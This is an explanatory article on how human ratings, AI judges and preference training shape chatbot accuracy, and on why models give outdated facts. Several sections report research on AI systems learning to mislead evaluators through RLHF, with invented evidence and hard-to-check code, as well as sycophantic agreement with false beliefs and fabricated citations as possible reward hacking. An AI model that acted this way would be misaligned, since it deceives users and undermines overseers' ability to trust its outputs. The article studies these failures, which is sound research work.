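Citations should make an answer easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots with web search and found that voters favoured answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers then used language models to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it.

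Voters favoured answers with more cited claims almost equally whether the citations supported the claims (a weight of 0.29 in the vote) or were irrelevant to them (0.27). With either weight, an advantage of one normalised unit would give a model about 57% of votes against an equally strong opponent. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The simplest explanation is that few voters opened the links, though the study did not record whether they did. Some of the "irrelevant" citations may also have come close to supporting their claims, since this group included claims that departed only slightly from the source.

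These weights are correlations, and Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments to establish causes. The researchers also do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Only about a fifth of the prompts were simple factual lookups; the rest were requests for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, where there may be no single correct answer.

Voters did sometimes react to outdated information. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and when the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that Wikipedia was often a poor source for questions about recent events. One user who asked about sports news preferred a more up-to-date answer citing a news outlet's sports pages to one based on Wikipedia. Someone who follows a sport may notice an outdated answer at once, but a person who has never heard of the Fenmark Trust has nothing to compare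 an answer about it with.

### Choices that people do not recognise as swapped

People may also prefer one text over another less strongly than their votes suggest. Psychologists have studied this through *choice blindness*, in which people don't notice that someone has switched their choice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and most did not notice when the experimenter handed them the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice.

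In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped in the kind of comparison that developers use in preference training. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On half of the trials, a new page then asked them to justify the answer they had selected, but four times per person it secretly showed the other answer. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

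One participant was asked to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one about the planet Venus appearing in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information".

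The 91% shows that people often could not recall, or did not defend, a choice they had made moments before. It is not an error rate for preference data, because no developer swaps the answers on purpose. Paid online workers may hesitate to tell a researcher that the page is wrong. 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and some described the swaps in a later questionnaire without having objected at the time. The texts were short, unfamiliar and often similar in quality, so many choices may have been close calls. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, while random choices would match 50%.

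In *Position*, a paper about what human feedback measures, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators have no stable opinion about what they rate and produce one because the task requires it. In one analysis, removing the annotators who gave the most inconsistent ratings of how harmful a text was changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness is partly a matter of values, so this result is weak evidence about factual questions. Two annotators are more likely to mean the same thing by "Is this true?" than by "Is this harmful?" or "Is this helpful?" But a clearer question doesn't make their votes more informative if neither of them can find out the answer.

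### AI judges and reward models

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. Reward models do a similar job during preference training. Both can apply the same standard to millions of answers, but that standard may depend on style.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that are common in AI-generated text: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they prepared pairs of answers to 100 questions. In one pair, about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer mentions less visceral fat and a lower risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists general benefits such as better "well-being".

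A language model made each pair by rewriting an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewriting the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Rewriting can change a text in many small ways, and this design makes it more likely that both versions share those changes and differ mainly in the chosen feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used their majority verdict as the standard for evaluating four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

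The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The AI judges picked the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time.

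Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. This measure may overstate the problem slightly, because participants could also choose a tie, and the formula counts people as preferring the plainer answer unless a majority chose the altered one. The pairs were also artificial, built to isolate features that usually occur alongside real differences in quality.

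Part of the bias seems to come from the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the four reward models, when only one of the two answers was structured, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the unwanted features. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and fell most for vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% because the training overcorrected a bias that was already weaker in these reward models than in people.

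The rewrites were meant to keep the substance of each answer, so this experiment shows how strongly style influences judges, but not how often they accept falsehoods. The preference for vagueness still matters for accuracy, because vague claims are hard to prove wrong and scoring them higher weakens the incentive to produce checkable ones.

Wu also tested whether AI judges would correct a false statement about which answer they had chosen. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of answers, and a follow-up message then congratulated each model on choosing the answer it had rejected. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33% of cases. The models' earlier reasoning was still visible in the conversation, so Wu repeated the test with only their choices left in it. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's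 acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Open disagreement had a much greater effect. When the message correctly identified the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. Many of the fifteen models were small or already old in 2026, and stronger ones might switch less often. The practical lesson for people using an AI judge is to keep their own opinion out of the prompt.

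A model may do better with AI judges without improving in other ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models had been trained and found no correlation between them.

An AI judge without outside evidence also can't check facts that changed after its training data end, and better training on style cannot fix this. If its data end in January 2026, it will probably mark down an answer written in October that correctly names Jonas Weil. Using several judges won't help much if their training data all end before March.

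### When judgement is more reliable

Judging accuracy is far easier with a reference answer. Steyvers and colleagues scored the trivia answers in their study by asking GPT-4o whether each one meant the same as the answer key. Its verdicts agreed with human scoring on 97% of 336 questions. GPT-4o only had to recognise whether two short phrases matched, which requires no knowledge of the subject. This method works as long as the key is correct and current, but it is harder to apply to long answers because a single key cannot cover every statement.

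Raters without an answer key do better when the answers differ greatly or when they put in more effort. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave the lower score to an answer written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time. Workers who went through the list of errors before giving an overall score also gave scores that matched the errors more closely than workers who had not seen the list. Asking specific questions first is an easy improvement, but it can only reveal errors the rater is able to find.

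There is less evidence on whether expertise helps. Among the twelve programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study, familiarity with a topic had no significant relation to missing errors, but the group was too small to rule one out. On Search Arena, three experts reviewed 100 votes and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is well above chance, and perfect agreement would be unlikely because only the user knows what they wanted from the answer. Judging which answer is preferable also differs from checking the facts, which can take an expert much longer than reading the answer.

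Voters can also respond to better information when they see no citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general chatbot arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over all 544 votes, neither version had a significant lead, but voters preferred the version with search on factual lookups. The researchers attributed this to that version's precise figures, dates and names. Such details are useful if they are right, and a model with search is more likely to get them right, but the invented answer about Daniel Croft had them too.

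Style can be a fair clue to quality. In Hosking and colleagues' table, answers in complex language contained fewer errors than those in simple language by the researchers' count, although crowd workers reported nearly the same error rate for both. Trusting complex language would have made a reader slightly better at picking accurate answers there, while trusting an assertive tone would have made them worse at it. Which clues are reliable depends on how the text was produced, which a developer can change.

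Steyvers and colleagues simulated one such change. From their experiment with varied explanations, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. In these cases, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy. However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they did not know enough to replace the model answers they doubted.

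## What does training on human preferences do to accuracy?

Even if raters only slightly prefer a wrong answer, preference training can greatly change what a model writes. This follows from the arithmetic that converts raters' choices into rewards and then rewards into probabilities.

### From choices to rewards to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry formula that ranks models on Chatbot Arena can also score single answers. Each answer then has a reward *r* in place of a model's strength, and the formula, rearranged, becomes

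*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(share who pick A / share who pick B)

Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

Suppose it is still 2025, and a model could give either of two answers when asked who runs the Fenmark Trust. One names Daniel Croft and gives confident details of his career. The other correctly names Ruth Adeyemi but includes a caveat. If raters pick the Croft answer 57% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28.

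Training then raises the average reward but charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard objective, which in the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one) is

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and a small β means that changing them adds only a small penalty.

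With only two answers, we can find the best tradeoff directly. Each extra point of probability for Croft adds reward at a constant rate of 0.28. The cost of that extra point is β times the amount by which Croft's log-odds have already risen. Training should therefore stop when the log-odds have risen by 0.28/β. For any number of answers, the same reasoning gives

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

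With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the model naming Croft rather than Adeyemi by e^2.8, or about 17. If the original model named Croft 20% of the time, the odds go from 1:4 to about 17:4, and the trained model names him 81% of the time.

| How often raters pick the false answer | False answers after training, β = 1 | False answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 16% | 1.5% |
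| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 57% | 25% | 81% |

If raters instead favor the true answer by the same amount, the same calculation shows that training nearly eliminates the false one. The table also applies to DPO, which skips the reward model but has the same optimum.

Real training only approximates this. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and developers may stop training long before the optimum. Reward models also generalise, so if raters preferred confident wording on one question, that preference can affect scores on questions for which nobody compared answers.

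Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a model gives some type of answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original frequency of that type. If the original model had named Croft 0.1% of the time, the same raters and the same β would raise this only to about 1.6%. Raters' mistakes are therefore fairly unlikely to affect a fact that the original model almost always gets right. The risk is greater for rare facts, which pretraining covers badly and for which the model's probability is often split among several answers.

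### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real readers. They distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time judge it correct, and how it does on the automatic score that training raises as a substitute for those people's judgments. A model's answers could score higher and convince more people without being correct more often.

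Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In QuALITY, a model answers a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which is correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average). The models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, have about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers first fine-tuned them on examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning on one of three reward signals.

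For QuALITY, one reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study, and another was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This resembles how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they used only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test score had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

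Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

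| | QuALITY, earlier judgements as reward | QuALITY, Arena votes as reward | APPS, two easiest tests as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the first reward signal, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

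The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and slightly longer on the later APPS programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), but the outputs had changed. On QuALITY, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, while the later version produced plausible statistics and internally consistent arguments. On APPS, the later model wrote denser programs, which evaluators found hard to read and so judged mainly by running tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier, more readable program had passed 58.3%.

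As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. The models' correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than with the other rewards. On QuALITY, this training did not improve the explanations, which were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On APPS, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

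### A failed replication

This became a widely cited example of ordinary preference training going wrong, but the training was less ordinary than it seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never received the passage. They scored an argument about a story using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

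A model in this position cannot learn to answer correctly, and its reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and its reward rose while its accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, even though the reward still came from Arena votes.

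Another run used the newer model with reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full text accounts for most of the gain, and the slight fall in the original setup probably depended on the older model or its lack of reasoning.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three reward signals and did not repeat the human evaluation. On APPS, they found milder problems. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the APPS result.

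In that version, Wen's team replies that truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since many raters judge answers without looking anything up. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the passage too.

The QuALITY results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has access to the truth, but they are weak evidence about preference training in general. If the control used the same shortened stories, it suggests that shortening them was not enough on its own to make the model much more persuasive, since that happened only when the reward favoured persuasive arguments. The APPS results have held up better, but they come from ten students and one small model.

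### Telling users what they want to hear

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour responses that endorse a user's stated false belief, which is one form of sycophancy. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user object to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

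The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so these reward models do not simply reward agreement.

Next, they drew *N* responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, which imitates stronger training as *N* grows. A larger *N* made the chosen response more often sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more often correct on the others. The table above shows the same pattern with invented figures (57% and 43%) instead of real reward models. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

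Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the same misconception then shapes both the prompt and the rating. If they are right, this would help explain why the 50 to 50 split among independent raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons looks harmless, while products that learn from their own users have had trouble.

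In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer blaming the problem on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they see an important difference between that and training on the choices of paid annotators.

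Training a model to sound friendly can also make it less accurate, even without ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the increase was larger when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

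The instructions for producing the warm style in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, with all factual details kept the same. The models presumably learned to validate more than feelings. If raters like warm answers, preference training will make models warmer and may make them less accurate, even if no rater ever chose a false statement over a true one.

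### Where accuracy improves

The main evidence that preference training can improve accuracy is InstructGPT, which made things up less often than GPT-3 and was more often truthful about common misconceptions. However, InstructGPT was also fine-tuned on examples, and GPT-3 had neither kind of training, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

One would nevertheless expect preference training to reduce misconceptions. Writers have repeated them so often that a pretrained model assigns them high probability, but many raters know better, and the training data usually contains the correction too. Suppose a model repeats a myth 60% of the time, and raters pick the true answer in 80% of comparisons. Even with a cautious β of 1, training reduces the myth's share to 27%. With β = 0.1, the myth almost disappears.

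When a model invents a birthday, it may give the true date a probability of 1 in 365, and raters without a source can't tell that date from the other 364. Their choices depend on wording, so training changes how the model states a date but leaves the date to chance. Hosking and colleagues found that raters also dislike refusals, so an honest "I don't know" may be rated below any of the dates.

People may also blame preference training for errors that an earlier stage introduced. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested three families of open models after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training, and at final release. Each version answered 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, including 300 that had no real source to cite. A language model with web search then checked the citations that databases could not confirm.

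On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated probability that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% after the final stage of training. On all three types of question, most of the increase came with fine-tuning on examples, and the rate then levelled off. Part of the increase arose because pretrained models rarely cite anything. In the smallest model family, 21% of answers contained a citation after pretraining, 62% after fine-tuning and 80% after preference training.

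Across all the questions, asking for at least two citations raised the later-stage models' fabrication rate from 34% to 74%, but lowered the pretrained models' rate from 9% to under 1%. Requests that asked for a longer answer but did not mention sources had a clearly smaller effect on the later-stage models, so length alone does not explain the increase.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the cited works exist. It rated the later-stage answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Search Arena voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so their votes would give a model much the same incentive. But the experiment did not vary the reward during training, and the models may just have learned to follow instructions to cite. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes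 the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". The levelling-off after fine-tuning makes explanations based on preference training alone look unlikely.

### Confidence after each stage

The objective in preference training has no term for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Poor calibration raises the loss in pretraining, but only the penalty for diverging from the original model discourages it in preference training, and a high enough reward outweighs that penalty.

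GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's plots covered one model and combined several kinds of later training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the stages in four open families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions by subtracting each model's accuracy from the average probability it gave to its chosen option. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher on average after preference training than after the earlier fine-tuning on examples, and it rose in all four families. Accuracy barely changed (−0.5 points).

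The models' confidence had mostly become more extreme, but it was still lower for answers that were more likely to be wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% to one of two options. If training squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the 70% becomes 84%, because 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) is about 0.84. The model is still right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 14 points. But its answers keep the same order from most to least certain, and taking square roots and rescaling again restores the original figures.

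Moon applied a correction of this kind, called temperature scaling, which fits a single number for each model. Afterwards, the preference-trained models' calibration error was within about 1.5 points of their predecessors'. Their ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones had also hardly changed. Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues had reported in 2022 that models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until their temperature was adjusted.

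This finding helps developers more than users, because developers can read a model's probabilities and correct them, while most users see only the text. It also may not apply to longer answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-trained models were poorly calibrated on free-form questions too, but unlike Moon, they did not isolate the preference stage.

Greater overconfidence also did not make every decision worse. Moon gave the models short factual questions, deducting three points for a wrong answer, awarding one for a right answer and giving zero for abstaining. Every model would have scored higher by always abstaining, but in all four families, scores were higher after preference training than after fine-tuning.

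### When raters help and when they harm

Preference training makes a model more accurate on a question if the model already gives the true answer some of the time and raters, on balance, recognise it. Training can't reinforce a true answer that the model never gives. If raters don't recognise the true answer, training reinforces whatever they respond to instead, and it makes the model less accurate if they lean towards a false answer.

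"On balance" here refers to the average of the raters' log-odds over all comparisons between the two kinds of answer, not the number of comparisons each kind wins. Shapira and colleagues show that this average determines which kind gains under weak training pressure. Suppose there are ten ways to phrase the true answer about Ruth Adeyemi. Nine of them lose to the Croft answer by 60 to 40, and the tenth, which quotes the trust's own announcement, wins by 99 to 1. The nine losses contribute about 0.405 each, or 3.6 in total, in favour of the Croft answer, and the one win contributes 4.6 against it. The true answer therefore gains overall, because one version of it was easy to verify.

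Adding more raters does not have this effect. If each of five raters independently has a 57% chance of picking the Croft answer, the majority picks it 63% of the time. A reward model trained on these majority verdicts gives Croft an advantage of 0.53 instead of 0.28. With β = 0.1, this raises Croft's share after training from 81% to 98%. Majority voting improves accuracy only when the typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

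In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers often leave unclear what they want from raters. When raters compare two poems, they may be speaking for the public, so they should be a representative sample of it. Raters who judge which of two answers is true are providing evidence, which requires relevant knowledge or a source. Coyne recommends collecting these judgements separately, with different raters and different ways of combining their votes. If raters are asked only which answer is better, the two kinds of judgement are mixed, and developers cannot tell from the resulting reward whether people liked an answer or had checked it. Developers can also correct factual errors in preference data after collecting it.

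Even expert raters with good sources can only judge an answer by the facts at the time. If they compared answers about the Fenmark Trust in January 2026, they were right to prefer the one that named Ruth Adeyemi. After Jonas Weil takes over in March, the reward model trained on that comparison will still give higher scores to answers that name Adeyemi.

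## Why do models give outdated answers?

A chatbot that answers from memory in October 2026 could name Ruth Adeyemi as director of the Fenmark Trust for several reasons. The simplest is that its training data end in January and Jonas Weil took over in March. If Weil had instead taken over in November 2025, the data might contain three notices of his appointment and several hundred older pages that call Adeyemi the director, and the model might still name her. It might also treat early 2026 as the present because nothing in the conversation gives a later date. Or the question might be unclear about the period. Someone filling out paperwork for a 2024 grant could ask "Who is the director of the Fenmark Trust?" and want Adeyemi's name.

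If a name changed after the model's training cutoff, the model has to get the new name from an outside source. If the training data includes the new name but uses the old one more often, a better question may be enough to get the new one.

### How quickly facts go out of date

Suppose a type of fact changes at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that one such fact survives a period of Δ years without changing is exp(−λΔ), so the share that is outdated after that time is

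share outdated = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

With a yearly rate of 10% and a period of 18 months, λΔ is 0.15 and the share is about 14%.

| Yearly rate of change | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 22% | 53% | 78% |

At a rate of 10% a year, about 2.5% of such facts would have been outdated in September 2026 for Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge cutoff was three months earlier, and 14.6% for Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff was nineteen months earlier.

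No single rate fits all facts, since birthdays never change and football clubs often replace their coaches. When a set of facts mixes both kinds, the simple formula overestimates the share that is outdated, especially over long periods. If half of the facts never change and the other half change at 20% a year, the average rate is 10%. After 18 months, 13% of the facts are outdated, which is close to the formula's result. After ten years, 43% are outdated, while the formula gives 63%. Many facts can also change at once, after an election or a new law.

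*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who leads a government, coaches a team or owns a company. The formula used each fact's rate of change before a model's cutoff to predict whether the fact had changed since. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, it rated the changed one as more likely to have changed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better than chance on the 8% of questions about facts with no earlier change on record.

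### Effective cutoffs earlier than the stated ones

The formula also needs a starting date, and a model's stated cutoff can be the wrong one. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted every version and called the month it predicted best its *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

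Models trained on a dataset called the Pile best fitted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the dataset. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were older than 2023.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons why models give outdated answers. First, developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a series of large downloads of the web, and even the recent ones contain many old pages and old copies of Wikipedia articles. Second, the software developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, for example in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, which gave the newer text more weight. Models trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats had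 an earlier effective cutoff.

These models are now old, and a different measure can give a different date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated cutoffs from grammar. They gave pretrained models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more probable than "was" or "were". Across 13 models, this estimate differed from the actual cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. For RedPajama, the grammar estimate was 2021, two years later than the Wikipedia estimate. A model can therefore be more up to date in its general use of language than in its knowledge of a particular source.

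Models' medical knowledge also declines gradually. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that differ between two versions of a clinical guideline. Each question in this test, TempoMed-Bench, offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%.

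Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because fewer authors have cited them so far. The format may also hide a drop at the cutoffs, since a model can sometimes pick a sensible treatment without having seen the guideline.

However, models do not always favor older text. When the question named the earlier guideline and asked what it recommended, the models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on the current guideline. Often they could no longer produce the old recommendation, or could not match it to its year.

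### When the newer fact is in memory

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), Hossain, Saha and colleagues measured how often a model has learned a newer fact but favours the older one. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. They compared the probabilities that four pretrained models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names. The old name had the higher probability in 53 to 54% of all cases.

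A model that never learned the newer name would also favour the older one. To exclude such cases, Hossain and colleagues added a date from the new holder's term to the question and kept only the records where the newer name then had a high enough probability. This left 28 to 66% of the records, depending on the model. In 4.1 to 10.3% of these, the model favoured the older name without a date and the newer name with one. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the most such cases, they made up only about one in eight of the records where the model favoured the older name without a date. In the rest, the newer name's probability was too low to pass the filter, or the model still favoured the older name when the question had a date.

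Putting a one-line date before the question restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts, while an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15 to 42%. The first range is partly due to selection, because the researchers had identified the conflicts by adding a date in different words. They also scored names they supplied themselves, but the models often named nobody when they wrote freely.

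In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested written answers from 67 models in everyday use. Vietnam had reduced its provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025, and they asked the models which province various old addresses were in. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 models gave the new province at least half of the time, so they had evidently learned about it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20, including GPT-6, named only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%.

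Adding "as of" and a recent month to the questions raised six of the 20 models to 100% correct answers. Correct answers to these dated questions are better evidence of stored knowledge than correct answers to questions that mentioned the reform, because a model can guess that a province has merged with its neighbour if the question mentions a merger. Three models that had failed the knowledge test improved by 19 to 43 percentage points when the questions named the reform, but got at most 8% right when the questions included only a date.

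Some of the outdated answers may be due to the wording of the question, since a question that names an abolished district could be asking for the province at the time. Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names, without the old district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85 to 93% of their answers, so the wording seems to explain most of their earlier errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform, which suggests that older text influenced its answers more.

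In evolveQA, a test built from time-stamped software updates and World Health Organization outbreak reports, models scored up to 31% lower than on questions about unchanging facts. Phan and Nguyen note that models in that test often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when they had no list. This fits the idea that models have stored some newer facts but recall older ones instead, although a list also makes the right answer easier to guess.

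For laws and regulations, an old answer may be the right one. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) point out that a customs rule remains correct for the period when it was in force, even after it is amended. An importer asking about goods that arrived in 2019 needs the 2019 rate. Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models on 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, and accuracy reached only 59.7% on questions that implied the date without stating it.

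### Today's date in the model and in the prompt

The year a model assumes it is comes largely from fine-tuning. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked a small model, OLMo2-1B, for the current year in different ways. Before fine-tuning, its answer depended on how they asked. Afterwards, it always answered 2023, the most common year in its fine-tuning examples. When they added 200 to every year in those examples, the model's answer also moved by 200 years.

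Developers can correct this by putting the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 different years on a version of OLMo2-1B trained with such prompts. The model gave the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the other models tested, Qwen3.5-27B always gave the right year and did best on tense, at 53%. A model that reports the date correctly may therefore still write as if the date were earlier.

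Phan and Nguyen found a similar gap in factual answers. When the system prompt contained today's date and step-by-step reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. Putting "as of" and the date in the question worked better. With reasoning on, seven of eight models then never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the date in the system prompt may establish the current date, while the date in the question limits what the question is about.

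These comparisons were designed after the first results were seen and mostly run once each, on 80 addresses, so small differences between models mean little. Giving a model the date can also cause new errors. It led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place some unchanged wards in neighbouring provinces, which cut their accuracy on unchanged wards by 18 to 21 points. A tool for looking up the date was no substitute for stating it, since five of six models without reasoning never used the tool unless the instructions told them to.

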